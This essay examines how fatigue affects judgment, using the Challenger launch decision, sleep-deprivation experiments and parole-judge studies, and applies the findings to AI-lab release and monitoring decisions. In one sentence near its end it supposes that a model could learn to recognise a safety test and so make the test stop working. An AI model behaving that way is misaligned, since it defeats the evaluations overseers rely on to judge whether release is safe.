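Nobody has published how much OpenAI's leaders slept before either GPT-4o release. Investigators did reconstruct the sleep of some NASA managers involved in launching the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers had warned those managers that it was too cold to launch.

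The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. In the cold the rubber stiffened and might not move fast enough to fill the gap that opened at ignition, so gas could burn through the joint.

### The teleconference

NASA called off a launch at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January because of high winds, and planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning. Soon afterwards, a manager from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, asked whether the forecast cold worried Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made them. Thiokol's engineers were worried, and by evening they had prepared charts to argue for a delay.

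The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Florida time and linked Utah, Alabama and the launch site at Kennedy Space Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, later took testimony from people at all three places. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

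The engineers' evidence was worrying but thin. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, described how gas had got past the first ring on the 53-degree flight and left grease as black as coal. NASA asked him to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. When somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C), Boisjoly replied that the damage on the colder flight was much worse.

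Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. Thiokol employees remember him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Commission that any such words were out of context, and that he had meant Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

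At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over their case again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and the three other executives then agreed to recommend a launch.

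When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol staff who had argued for a delay, still regrets that silence, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). The officials with final authority over the launch never learned of the engineers' objections. Mulloy telephoned one of those officials shortly before midnight, but discussed only the weather facing the booster recovery ships.

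### The burden of proof

In an ordinary launch review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later.

The engineers could not have met that standard. They could show that cold increased the risk but, as Russell told Michigan Public, not that the rings would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

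When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The shuttle flies if engineers must prove it is dangerous, but waits if managers must prove it is safe. This is true even when everyone in the room is wide awake and agrees on every measurement. OpenAI's expert testers faced the same problem in 2025.

### What investigators found about sleep

The Rogers Commission published its evidence on tiredness in an appendix on human factors. Investigators interviewed the people at Marshall and Kennedy who had joined the teleconference and reconstructed what each had done in the previous five days. They found that certain key managers had had "minimal sleep" the night before the call, or had got up so early that they had been awake and on duty for extended periods. The appendix attributes this to the launch attempt on 27 January. NASA called off the attempt after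 noon, so the managers presumably lost sleep by starting early for it.

The text of the appendix doesn't name these managers or say how long they slept. According to a widely repeated account, which HuffPost credits to a 1988 report, some had slept only two hours before arriving at work at 1 a.m. If that is accurate and refers to 27 January, they had been awake for at least 22 hours when Thiokol announced its reversal at 11 p.m.

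Investigators tied the managers' fatigue only loosely to the decision, writing that lost sleep and irregular hours "may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the teleconference at Marshall". The Commission declined to draw specific conclusions about how work schedules had affected anyone's judgment. The memorandum on the interviews dates from late April, so some people may have been recalling their bedtimes almost three months later. The investigators did not record the sleep of the four Thiokol executives who changed the recommendation.

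Later accounts often make the link look firmer. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review of sleep research, lists the launch decision among catastrophes involving errors linked to sleep loss, based on this appendix. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that last-minute decisions on the launch came before sunrise. Its story was about a panel of sleep scientists that had found no proof of cause and effect. But the teleconference ended at about 11:15 p.m., and when Mulloy told Marshall's director about the dispute at five the next morning, he described it as settled.

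The same appendix contains a much better example of fatigue contributing to a mistake. On 6 January 1986, during the countdown for a different shuttle, console operators at Kennedy misread error messages from a faulty switch, pressed "Continue" and unknowingly drained 18,000 pounds (about 8 tonnes) of liquid oxygen from the fuel tank. The loss chilled an engine inlet below its permitted temperature, which halted the countdown 31 seconds before lift-off. The operators were 11 hours into a 12-hour night shift, their third in a row. Their employer, Lockheed, investigated and named fatigue as a major factor, along with a badly designed display, poor training and communication, and too few staff.

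In that case, investigators knew how long the operators had been on duty and exactly what they did wrong. Misreading a screen at the end of a night shift is a typical effect of fatigue. In the teleconference, the managers made a judgment that rested people had also gotten wrong in the years before.

### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. The Commission had portrayed the managers as breaking rules to put the schedule ahead of safety. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) writes that she first shared this view but abandoned it after she checked three supposed violations and found that each had followed NASA's procedures.

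After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission took this to mean that Mulloy had ignored a ban on flying. Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review.

Vaughan calls the underlying process the normalization of deviance. After a flight, engineers would find damage that the design was not supposed to allow and treat it as a possible danger. They would analyse it, decide how much damage the joint could tolerate, and classify the risk as acceptable. The next shuttle would come back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis and made it a precedent for accepting slightly more damage. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written many of these assessments, and Boisjoly too had considered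 the boosters an acceptable risk until that night.

Senior officials had little chance of noticing the drift. Arguments over the boosters could take a day at the lowest level of review, but were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, likewise concludes that the Commission oversimplified. It traces the problem to a pressure test in 1977, in which the joint bent open instead of squeezing the rings tighter. Two Marshall engineers called the design "completely unacceptable" in 1979. Their managers could point to a string of successful motor firings, and sincerely believed the joint was safe.

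In Vaughan's account, the teleconference repeated this pattern. The cold was one more anomaly, the engineers had no numbers to show it was unacceptable, and everyone decided in the usual way. If this is right, rested managers following the same rules would probably have launched too.

### Pressure from managers

When Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people it described, Boisjoly objected, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint is fair, because he and Thompson had worked in the same culture as everyone else and still argued against the launch until their managers stopped listening. Thiokol's engineers had also once caused a two-month delay, so the culture did not always lead to a launch.

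In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) found Vaughan's book mostly persuasive but too quick to clear the managers. People can follow every rule and still know they are taking an unreasonable risk, so showing that they followed the rules "tends to assume what needs to be proven". Vaughan also had less access to events at Thiokol than at NASA, and people there may have been more worried than the documents suggest. Meiksins adds that Thiokol was a contractor facing an angry customer.

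As Thiokol's customer, NASA had a lot of power over the company. Michigan Public reports that Thiokol's contract was worth $800 million, was up for renewal that year, and imposed a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Russell recalls pressure from senior company officials as well as from NASA.

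The managers accused of applying pressure or yielding to it mostly denied doing so. Mulloy said he was testing the engineers' reasoning, as he would with any contractor. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before many other launches. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. Lund, whose vote mattered most, said Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed.

Vaughan and the critics disagree more about blame than about what happened. If the managers knowingly gambled, as the critics argue, NASA needed different managers. Vaughan sees them as decent people applying bad rules, which would mean that their replacements would have made the same mistake.

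### Fatigue or organisation

Fatigue cannot explain why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings, because managers accepted that risk repeatedly over several years and can't have been short of sleep every time. It also doesn't explain Thiokol's reversal well. The executives who voted for it were in Utah, where it was between 8:30 and 9 in the evening, and nothing is known about how they had slept. The tired managers were at NASA, and Hardy had told Thiokol that he would not overrule a recommendation to wait.

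Tiredness also doesn't seem to explain why Mulloy failed to tell the senior officials. NASA sorted problems by management level, and he regarded this one as a booster matter that his own level had resolved. Weeks later, after he had had time to sleep, he told the Commission that he still thought so, though by then he had a reputation to defend.

Vaughan's theory does not easily explain how Marshall's managers handled the burden of proof that night. By the usual rules, a contractor's doubts should have been enough to stop the launch, and Lund said that Marshall had never challenged Thiokol in this way before. Lost sleep could have made the managers more irritable and less willing to rethink their plans. In laboratory experiments, people who are short of sleep are slower to revise their beliefs. Lost sleep could also explain why none of the managers noticed that they were asking for the wrong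 kind of proof.

But other circumstances were unusual too, and might have exasperated even a well-rested manager. Thiokol had hardly ever advised against a launch, and this one had already been delayed several times. A 53-degree limit would also have ruled out many winter days just when NASA was trying to show that the shuttle could fly all year round.

Fatigue could still have mattered indirectly. If tired NASA managers at Marshall spoke more harshly than they would have when rested, that may have helped push Thiokol's executives to reverse their first recommendation, since NASA was their biggest customer. But a rested Mulloy would probably have made the same objections, since he made them again at the hearings, and Thiokol would have had the same contract to protect.

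The investigators suggested that NASA stop managers from doing office work and launch duty on the same day. That would have given some of them more sleep on 26 January, but the launch director, Gene Thomas, would still not have known that Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait. He testified that with the information about the 53-degree limit "we wouldn't have launched". NASA later changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, with different managers in charge, investigators again found that organisational barriers had blocked critical safety information.

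## What sleep experiments show about judgment

The Challenger investigators could not establish how much lost sleep had mattered, because nobody could rerun the teleconference with the same managers well rested. Sleep researchers can come close to such a rerun by choosing at random who sleeps and who stays up, giving everyone the same task and comparing the results.

### How the experiments work

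Researchers tire their volunteers either by keeping them awake for at least one whole night (total sleep deprivation) or by shortening their sleep every night (sleep restriction). Total deprivation is more common in laboratories, partly because it produces large deficits in less time, according to *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a 2022 review. But reports from AI labs mostly describe long weeks, not nights without sleep, so restriction experiments are a better guide to executives during a launch. Total deprivation experiments are more relevant to a responder who has been up all night.

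The standard measure of alertness is the psychomotor vigilance test. A volunteer watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a signal appears, at irregular intervals of two to ten seconds. Rested young adults usually react in about 0.3 seconds. Researchers count any reaction slower than half a second as a lapse. According to *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007), they assume that lapses reflect microsleeps, in which the brain briefly starts to fall asleep. As sleep loss continues, a lapse can last more than ten seconds.

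Researchers also use gambling games, because pressing a button doesn't test judgment. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks and learn from their wins and losses which decks lose money in the long run. The 34 volunteers in *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation* quickly learned to avoid the risky decks when they were rested. After 49.5 hours awake, they made riskier choices as the game went on. Rule-learning tasks are similar, except that the experimenter may change the rule halfway through without telling the participants.

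### Two weeks of short nights

In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers concluded that people could sleep for four to six hours a night with little harm. Few of them kept their volunteers in a laboratory, so most could not be sure how long the volunteers slept or whether they drank coffee. The British sleep researcher James Horne proposed that only the first four or five hours were essential "core" sleep. He later raised the figure to six hours, according to *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003).

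Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, ran a much stricter experiment with 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. They randomly assigned people to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed for 14 nights in a row, and in a companion experiment they kept another group awake for three nights. The people on restricted sleep all got up at 7:30 a.m., with the six-hour group going to bed at 1:30 and the four-hour group at 3:30. During the day they could read, watch films and talk to staff, but not have caffeine. They took a set of tests every two hours.

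The four-hour and six-hour groups got steadily worse on every task. Banks and Dinges report that by the seventh day, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses a day over nine tests, and the four-hour group averaged 70. Lapses were still rising on the fourteenth day. The eight-hour group hardly changed.

After two weeks of six hours or less in bed each night, people did as badly as those who had missed up to two whole nights of sleep. *Sustained Reduced Sleep Can Have Serious Consequences* (2003), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, gives the equivalent as up to three days without sleep. The higher figure fits the worst results for attention, but the researchers themselves summarize the effect as up to two nights.

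Another laboratory found similar results that year. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) describes 66 volunteers who spent 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed each night for a week. Lapses increased day by day in the three-hour and five-hour groups. The seven-hour group had no more lapses than before, but reacted more slowly.

Van Dongen and colleagues could predict lapses in all their groups from the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone awake for 18 hours a day exceeds that limit by 2.16 hours daily, or about 30 hours over two weeks. A person who stays up continuously reaches the same total after 46 hours, towards the end of a second night without sleep.

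The same calculation may explain why missing a night's sleep is worse than losing the same amount gradually. Staying up all night and through the next day adds 24 hours of excess wakefulness, while sleeping six hours instead of eight for four nights adds fewer than nine.

### Feeling only slightly sleepy

The volunteers in the 2003 experiment also rated how sleepy they felt. Their ratings rose after the first short nights and then barely changed, while their lapses kept increasing. The ratings did not clearly differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups. At the end of the two weeks, when both groups were performing at their worst, they reported feeling only slightly sleepy.

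People who miss a whole night, in contrast, feel sleepy at once. An on-call responder who has been up since yesterday morning probably knows they are tired. An executive who has slept six hours a night for three weeks may not, perhaps because people compare how they feel today with how they felt yesterday. If a lab asks its staff to step aside when they feel too tired to decide, the responder will probably do so, but the executive probably won't.

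The volunteers rated their sleepiness, not their performance, so some may have felt only slightly sleepy and still known they were doing badly. Sleepiness also doesn't always level off. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* compares several restriction experiments, including one in which people on six hours a night reported strong cumulative effects from the second night. Feelings may therefore be a better guide for some people than the 2003 experiment suggests, but a lab has no easy way to know which people.

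People also differ in how much sleep loss harms them, and *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues, 2004) found that these differences behave like a stable trait. Some people show little impairment until their sleep is severely restricted, so a leader who claims to do well on five hours may be right. Such people may even be common among AI lab leaders, if others leave because they can't stand the hours. But feeling fine is poor evidence that someone is resistant to sleep loss. A ten-minute reaction test would be better evidence, although someone who does well on it may still have trouble with other tasks, such as holding several facts in mind.

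### Attention suffers more than logic

Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, combined the results of 70 articles to find out which abilities suffer most when people stay awake for up to 48 hours. They expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, so that they could compare very different tests.

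| Ability | Typical task | Average effect of sleep loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention (lapses) | Press a button when a signal appears | −0.76 |
| Working memory (accuracy) | Hold a few items in mind and use them | −0.56 |
| Complex attention (accuracy) | Respond to some signals and ignore others | −0.48 |
| Short-term memory (recall) | Learn a list of words | −0.38 |
| Processing speed (accuracy) | Match symbols to digits quickly | −0.25 (could be chance) |
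| Reasoning (accuracy) | Solve logic puzzles | −0.13 (could be chance) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.76 means the average sleep-deprived person does worse than about 78% of rested people. For reasoning, the figure is 55%, close to the 50% expected if lost sleep made no difference.

*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, a 2012 experiment, similarly found that restricted sleep harmed alertness and sustained attention more than working memory and planning.

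The small effect on reasoning gives only limited reassurance about tired people's judgment. It comes from just 12 results, which range from a slight improvement to a loss of more than one standard deviation. Most of that spread could be chance, because the average experiment in the whole collection had only 21 people. The figures show that tired people can still solve puzzles, but not whether they make good decisions, because Lim and Dinges left out experiments on decision-making. Researchers had measured decisions in too many different ways to average the results.

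Performance on puzzles may be unusually resistant to sleep loss. Horne argued in 1988 that people find complex tests absorbing and try harder to compensate for their tiredness. Such tests also often supply possible answers, whereas someone investigating an alarm has to think of the explanations first.

The pace of the work may matter too. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between total sleep deprivation and performance*, an older analysis of 27 studies by Koslowsky and Babkoff, found larger effects when the task set the pace than when people could work at their own speed. Someone responding to an alarm can't choose the pace, but a release committee can usually slow down and reread unless the launch date is fixed. Lim and Dinges could not check this finding because nearly all the tests of a given ability in their collection had the same kind of pacing, either self-paced or not.

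Sleep loss also makes it harder to take in new material. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, another meta-analysis, found that people who lost sleep before learning something remembered less of it, by an average of 0.62 standard deviations. A responder who reads a handover note after a sleepless night may understand all of it but later forget that it mentioned a warning from last month.

### When the rules change

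Horne, who had proposed core sleep, and Harrison wanted a task more like a manager's job. *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (1999) describes a marketing game in which players had to read a lot of information and revise their plans as conditions changed. Ten trained and highly motivated people played it during two 36-hour trials, one with a night's sleep and one without.

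The players' results collapsed after 32 to 36 hours awake. They repeated the same errors, thought more rigidly and had great difficulty recognising that the situation had changed. The researchers also gave them a critical reasoning test to check that they could still understand what they read. The players did as well as usual on it, so they were failing to act on information they understood.

Ten people is a very small sample, although having each person play both rested and tired makes the comparison more precise. The collapse also came only after 32 hours awake, which is three the next afternoon for someone who gets up at seven in the morning. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of working through the day after a sleepless night than of deciding something at midnight.

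Paul Whitney and colleagues at Washington State University (WSU) later used a simpler task to isolate the problem. In their study, *Feedback Blunting* (2015), 26 people spent six days in a laboratory, and half of them went without sleep for 62 hours. The volunteers saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. They earned pretend money for correct responses and lost it for errors. Once they had learned which numbers to respond to, the researchers reversed the rule without telling them.

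According to WSU's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters*, rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived group had almost no success even after 40. Lapses of attention could not explain the difference, and sleep loss had no significant effect on a working-memory test. Skin normally conducts electricity slightly better when a person is aroused, but the sleep-deprived volunteers' skin reacted less to wins and losses. Whitney's team suggests that sleep-deprived people may still notice an error but be less affected by it, either because it has less emotional force or because they do not connect it with the choice that led to it.

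A responder at an AI lab faces a similar reversal when a kind of alert that has always been harmless turns out to be dangerous. But the responder is unlikely to have been awake for anywhere near 62 hours, and has minutes to think. Hans Van Dongen, one of the researchers, told WSU that a sleep-deprived person's brain "simply can't process feedback". That claim is too sweeping for an experiment with 13 people in each group.

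Some evidence suggests that milder sleep loss has a related effect. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which 56 adults stayed awake for one night and their brains then responded less to winning and losing. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, published in November 2025, suggests that restricted sleep causes a more selective change. People on short sleep became more sensitive to rewards but seemed to put less effort into combining results from several rounds. If executives behave the same way after weeks of short nights, they might give the latest encouraging test result too much weight compared with a series of earlier warnings.

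This study's title refers to reward, which a launch provides in plenty, but the researchers offer their explanation only as a possibility.

### Whether tired people take more risks

Experiments on risk have produced less consistent results. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours, starting at 7 a.m. Seven times during the experiment, the students bet on the roll of a die, choosing either a single number to win or lose 1,000 yuan, or two, three or four numbers for smaller sums. A bet on one number loses 667 yuan on average, while a bet on four gains 33.

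The students placed more of the bad bets after 20, 32 and 36 hours awake than at the start. They also became less likely to switch to a safer bet after losing a risky one, but after winning a good bet, they stuck with it as often as before. This fits the idea that sleep loss weakens the response to bad news.

But the weaker response to losses had already appeared after 8 hours, at about three in the afternoon, before anyone had lost any sleep. Xu and colleagues did not report a significant difference at 36 hours, when the effect should have been obvious. They also had no rested group for comparison, so the students may simply have become bored with the game.

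*Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making* (Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) found that tired people became more cautious. Thirteen volunteers lay propped up in bed for 39 hours in dim light, with identical snacks every hour, so that nothing around them indicated the time. Every two hours they inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump added to their imaginary winnings, which they lost if the balloon burst.

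The volunteers took the most risk after 5.5 hours awake, around midday, and less after 29.5 hours. Those two tests were exactly a day apart, so the body clock cannot explain the difference. Lost sleep could explain it, but so could spending a day and a half in bed playing for imaginary money. Lapses of attention rose from 19.5 hours awake onwards, as expected from other experiments.

*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 articles published since 2014, with 2,276 participants in total. Sleep loss was associated with worse decisions in 16 of the articles and had no significant effect in 6. Nine articles reported riskier choices. These counts weight small and large experiments equally and do not show the size of the effects, so they cannot establish how much a lost night of sleep affects decisions.

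The studies disagree partly because they test different things. Three of the six articles that found no significant effect were about economic choices, such as whether to take a small sum now or wait for a larger one. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* covers three other sleep experiments on such choices, each with only about 30 people. Preferring money now to money later is partly a matter of taste, and people can express that preference without learning anything new, whereas the Iowa Gambling Task requires learning. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* argues that sleep loss mainly harms the ability to connect a choice with its outcome, which would explain why sleep-deprived people can fail at card games and still reason well.

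The amount and kind of sleep loss also matter. Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues describe one experiment in which losing an hour a night made no difference to gambling. In another, several short nights led people to take more risks, but a single night without sleep did not. In a third, short nights impaired people's ability to combine several pieces of information more than a night awake did. Men and women may also react differently. In one lottery experiment, men took more risks after losing sleep and women took fewer.

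Small samples also explain some of the conflicting results. If sleep loss worsened decisions by half a standard deviation, an experiment that tested 21 people both rested and tired would detect it only about 60% of the time. Other experiments may not have made people tired enough. The volunteers in *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol* took no more risks in a balloon-inflating task after losing sleep, but they had no more lapses of attention either, so this is weak evidence that sleep loss doesn't affect judgment.

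An exhausted executive might approve a release too readily or hold one back out of unusual caution, and these experiments do not support a prediction of recklessness. There is stronger evidence that tired people fail to adapt to new information, though it also comes from small experiments.

### Comparisons with alcohol

Articles about sleep often compare tired people with drunk ones. IMD, a business school, tells executives that being awake for 20 hours impairs them as much as being legally drunk.

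A comparison between sleep loss and alcohol applies only to the task used to make it. Researchers find the amount of alcohol that lowers people's scores on that task as much as a given number of hours awake. Sleep loss has a large effect on reaction tests and a small one on logic puzzles, so a different task could give a very different amount. Comparisons with the legal limit for drivers also depend on the country, because the limit varies.

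Time of day further complicates the comparison with drunkenness, because attention can improve as someone stays awake longer but not as they drink more. Someone who gets up at seven has been awake for 20 hours at three in the morning, when the body clock alone would make them less alert. In the experiment by Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues, attention was worst the morning after the missed night and improved somewhat that afternoon, even though people had been awake longer.

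The comparison between sleep loss and drunkenness is a useful warning against driving home after working all night, but it doesn't show that an executive who has been up for 20 hours will judge a safety report as a drunk person would.

### From volunteers to AI labs

Most of the volunteers in these experiments were healthy people in their twenties and thirties, and they were learning unfamiliar games, whereas staff at AI labs know their work well. Lim and Dinges expect well-learned knowledge to survive a night without sleep, so an experienced evaluator should still be able to do a routine analysis. That experience may be less useful when a model does something nobody has seen before.

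The stakes were also artificial. People may try harder when a decision matters, and Horne's argument implies that effort can make up for some sleep loss, but the players of the marketing game tried hard and still failed. Many of the experiments banned coffee, which would presumably restore some alertness. On the other hand, a push before a launch can last longer than two weeks, and lapses in the 2003 experiment were still rising at that point.

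In the laboratory, volunteers usually decided alone and without notes. At a company, a colleague can point out that the situation has changed, and a written record can make up for a bad memory. This protection is weaker if everyone has worked the same hours, because several tired reviewers may miss the same change. Experiments on individuals would not reveal this kind of common-cause failure. Studies of doctors and others who work at night can test some of these differences directly.

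Lapses in attention should harm live monitoring more than other tasks at an AI lab, because a signal can disappear during a brief lapse. A tired reviewer can reread a transcript, but only if they realise they missed something. A responder who is used to harmless alerts will probably need more evidence to recognise a dangerous one when tired than when rested.

A tired team can probably still tell whether a test result is above a written threshold, or follow a safety argument that someone else has set out clearly. It is more likely to miss a sign that the test has stopped working, for example because the model has learned to recognise the test.

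## Field records of judges, doctors and executives

Courts, hospitals and companies keep records of experienced people making decisions that matter, often including the time of each decision, whereas sleep laboratories test volunteers on unfamiliar games for small stakes. Researchers have used these records mainly to look for decision fatigue, a disputed effect in which making many decisions in a row worsens the later ones. Unlike sleep loss, it could in theory affect someone who slept well. The best-known evidence for it comes from parole hearings in Israel.

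### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average. They heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Most of the cases were prisoners' requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each judge's day into three sessions.

The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a break. All eight judges were more likely to rule for a prisoner at the beginning of a session than at the end.

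Danziger and colleagues suggest that the judges grew mentally tired and chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2, and the written rulings were almost twice as long when the judge granted the request. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the decision, usually for about a month. But the researchers did not directly measure the judges' mental state and could not tell whether food or rest explained the change after a break.

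The effect is suspiciously large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals 1.96 standard deviations. That is more than twice the largest average effect of sleep loss in Lim and Dinges' analysis. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from very different measures, but it would be strange if a morning of hearings impaired people more than a night without sleep.

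### Which prisoners came last

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the cases did not come in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole. This order would make approvals fall during a session even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers, but according to Glöckner, they did not say whether it was still as steep.

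It is still unclear how the cases were ordered. In 2011 Danziger and colleagues wrote that the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. But in later data from the same setting, only about 40% of prisoners had a lawyer. Officials told the researchers who collected those data that the prison service had set the order at random.

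### How a judge who never tires could produce the pattern

Glöckner himself objects that sensible time management can make approvals fall. A judge might sit for at most 20 minutes between breaks and need 5 minutes to refuse a request and 8 to grant one. One prisoner in three deserves parole, the prisoners come in random order, and she decides every case correctly. If she guesses from the thickness of the next file that the case won't fit before the break, she stops early and hears it first afterwards.

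Suppose a judge has spent 13 minutes granting one parole request and refusing another. The 7 minutes left in the session are enough to refuse a request but not to grant one. If the next prisoner deserves parole, she takes her break first, and that prisoner becomes the first approval of the next session. If the next prisoner doesn't, she refuses the request before the break, as the session's third ruling.

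| Place in the session | Cases the judge has time for | Share she approves in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| First | Any, including long cases held over from before the break | 49% |
| Second | Any | 33% |
| Third | An approval only if she refused the first two | 17% |
| Fourth | Refusals only | 0% |

Approvals fall from about half to zero, although every prisoner gets the right answer.

Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases, using the average durations from the real hearings and limiting each session to an hour. Approvals fell from about 45% to almost nothing over a session. With five minutes left, 46% of refusals would still fit, but only 12% of approvals. Danziger and colleagues had also left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph because few sessions lasted that long. This made the fall look steeper, since the case that runs up against a break tends to be long, and long cases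 are more often approvals.

The time-management explanation works best if judges have some idea how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew no details in advance. When Glöckner removed this foresight from the simulation, approvals fell by only about 15 percentage points. Time management also cannot easily explain why judges granted so many requests first thing in the morning, as they are unlikely to have held long cases over from the day before. Glöckner estimates that time management accounts for 15 to 45 points of the fall, and accepts that tiredness may have contributed to the rest.

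### A second set of parole rulings

Two of the original researchers and two colleagues later collected new data from the same parole boards. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) reports that approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session, less than half the decline in the original study.

The researchers also tested both objections. Prisoners who came later were less likely to have a lawyer, and prisoners with lawyers were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole. But approvals declined in both groups. Early cases were not noticeably longer, as they should have been if judges had saved long cases for after the break. The decline shrank but did not disappear when the researchers left out the last three cases of each session.

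The paper's main question was whether parole prevents reoffending, and its answer gives some reason to doubt that cases were heard in random order. Prisoners heard later in a session were more likely to return to prison within a few years. Meier and colleagues attribute this to the extra time those prisoners served. On that reading, parole lowers a borderline prisoner's chance of return by an estimated 64 percentage points, in a group where only 42% returned at all. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be far lower. It is also possible that prisoners heard later tended to be riskier in ways the files did not record, and that the judges refused them parole for good reason.

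Meier and colleagues argue against this. Of the 12 characteristics they checked, only whether a prisoner had a lawyer varied clearly with their place in the session. They calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole decline. A modest effect of case order on these judges is therefore plausible, but evidence from one court system cannot establish a general rule. Meier and colleagues also mention a study of asylum judges that found the opposite pattern, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed.

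### Ego depletion

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, a broader theory that the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues named in 1998. They proposed that people have a limited supply of self-control, which runs down with use. If decisions draw on the same supply, a judge who has made a dozen rulings has less left for the next.

*Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment on ego depletion. Half the volunteers begin with a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. The other half do an easy version in which the word and ink match. Everyone then does a second self-control task, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it.

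For years, experiments seemed to show that using self-control depletes it. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) found a medium-sized average effect of 0.62 standard deviations across the published experiments. But small experiments are easier to publish when their results are striking, and another team that corrected for this found an effect close to zero. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, which also failed to find the effect, notes a further suspicion that researchers had analysed their data in several ways until they got a positive result.

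Twenty-three laboratories then agreed on a procedure and an analysis before collecting any data. They tested 2,141 people and found an average effect of 0.04, which chance could easily produce (*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, 2016). Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another leading proponent of the theory, disputed the result. According to Discover Magazine's *the end of ego depletion theory*, they said they had approved the task under time pressure and for lack of alternatives. They promised to run their own test with better procedures.

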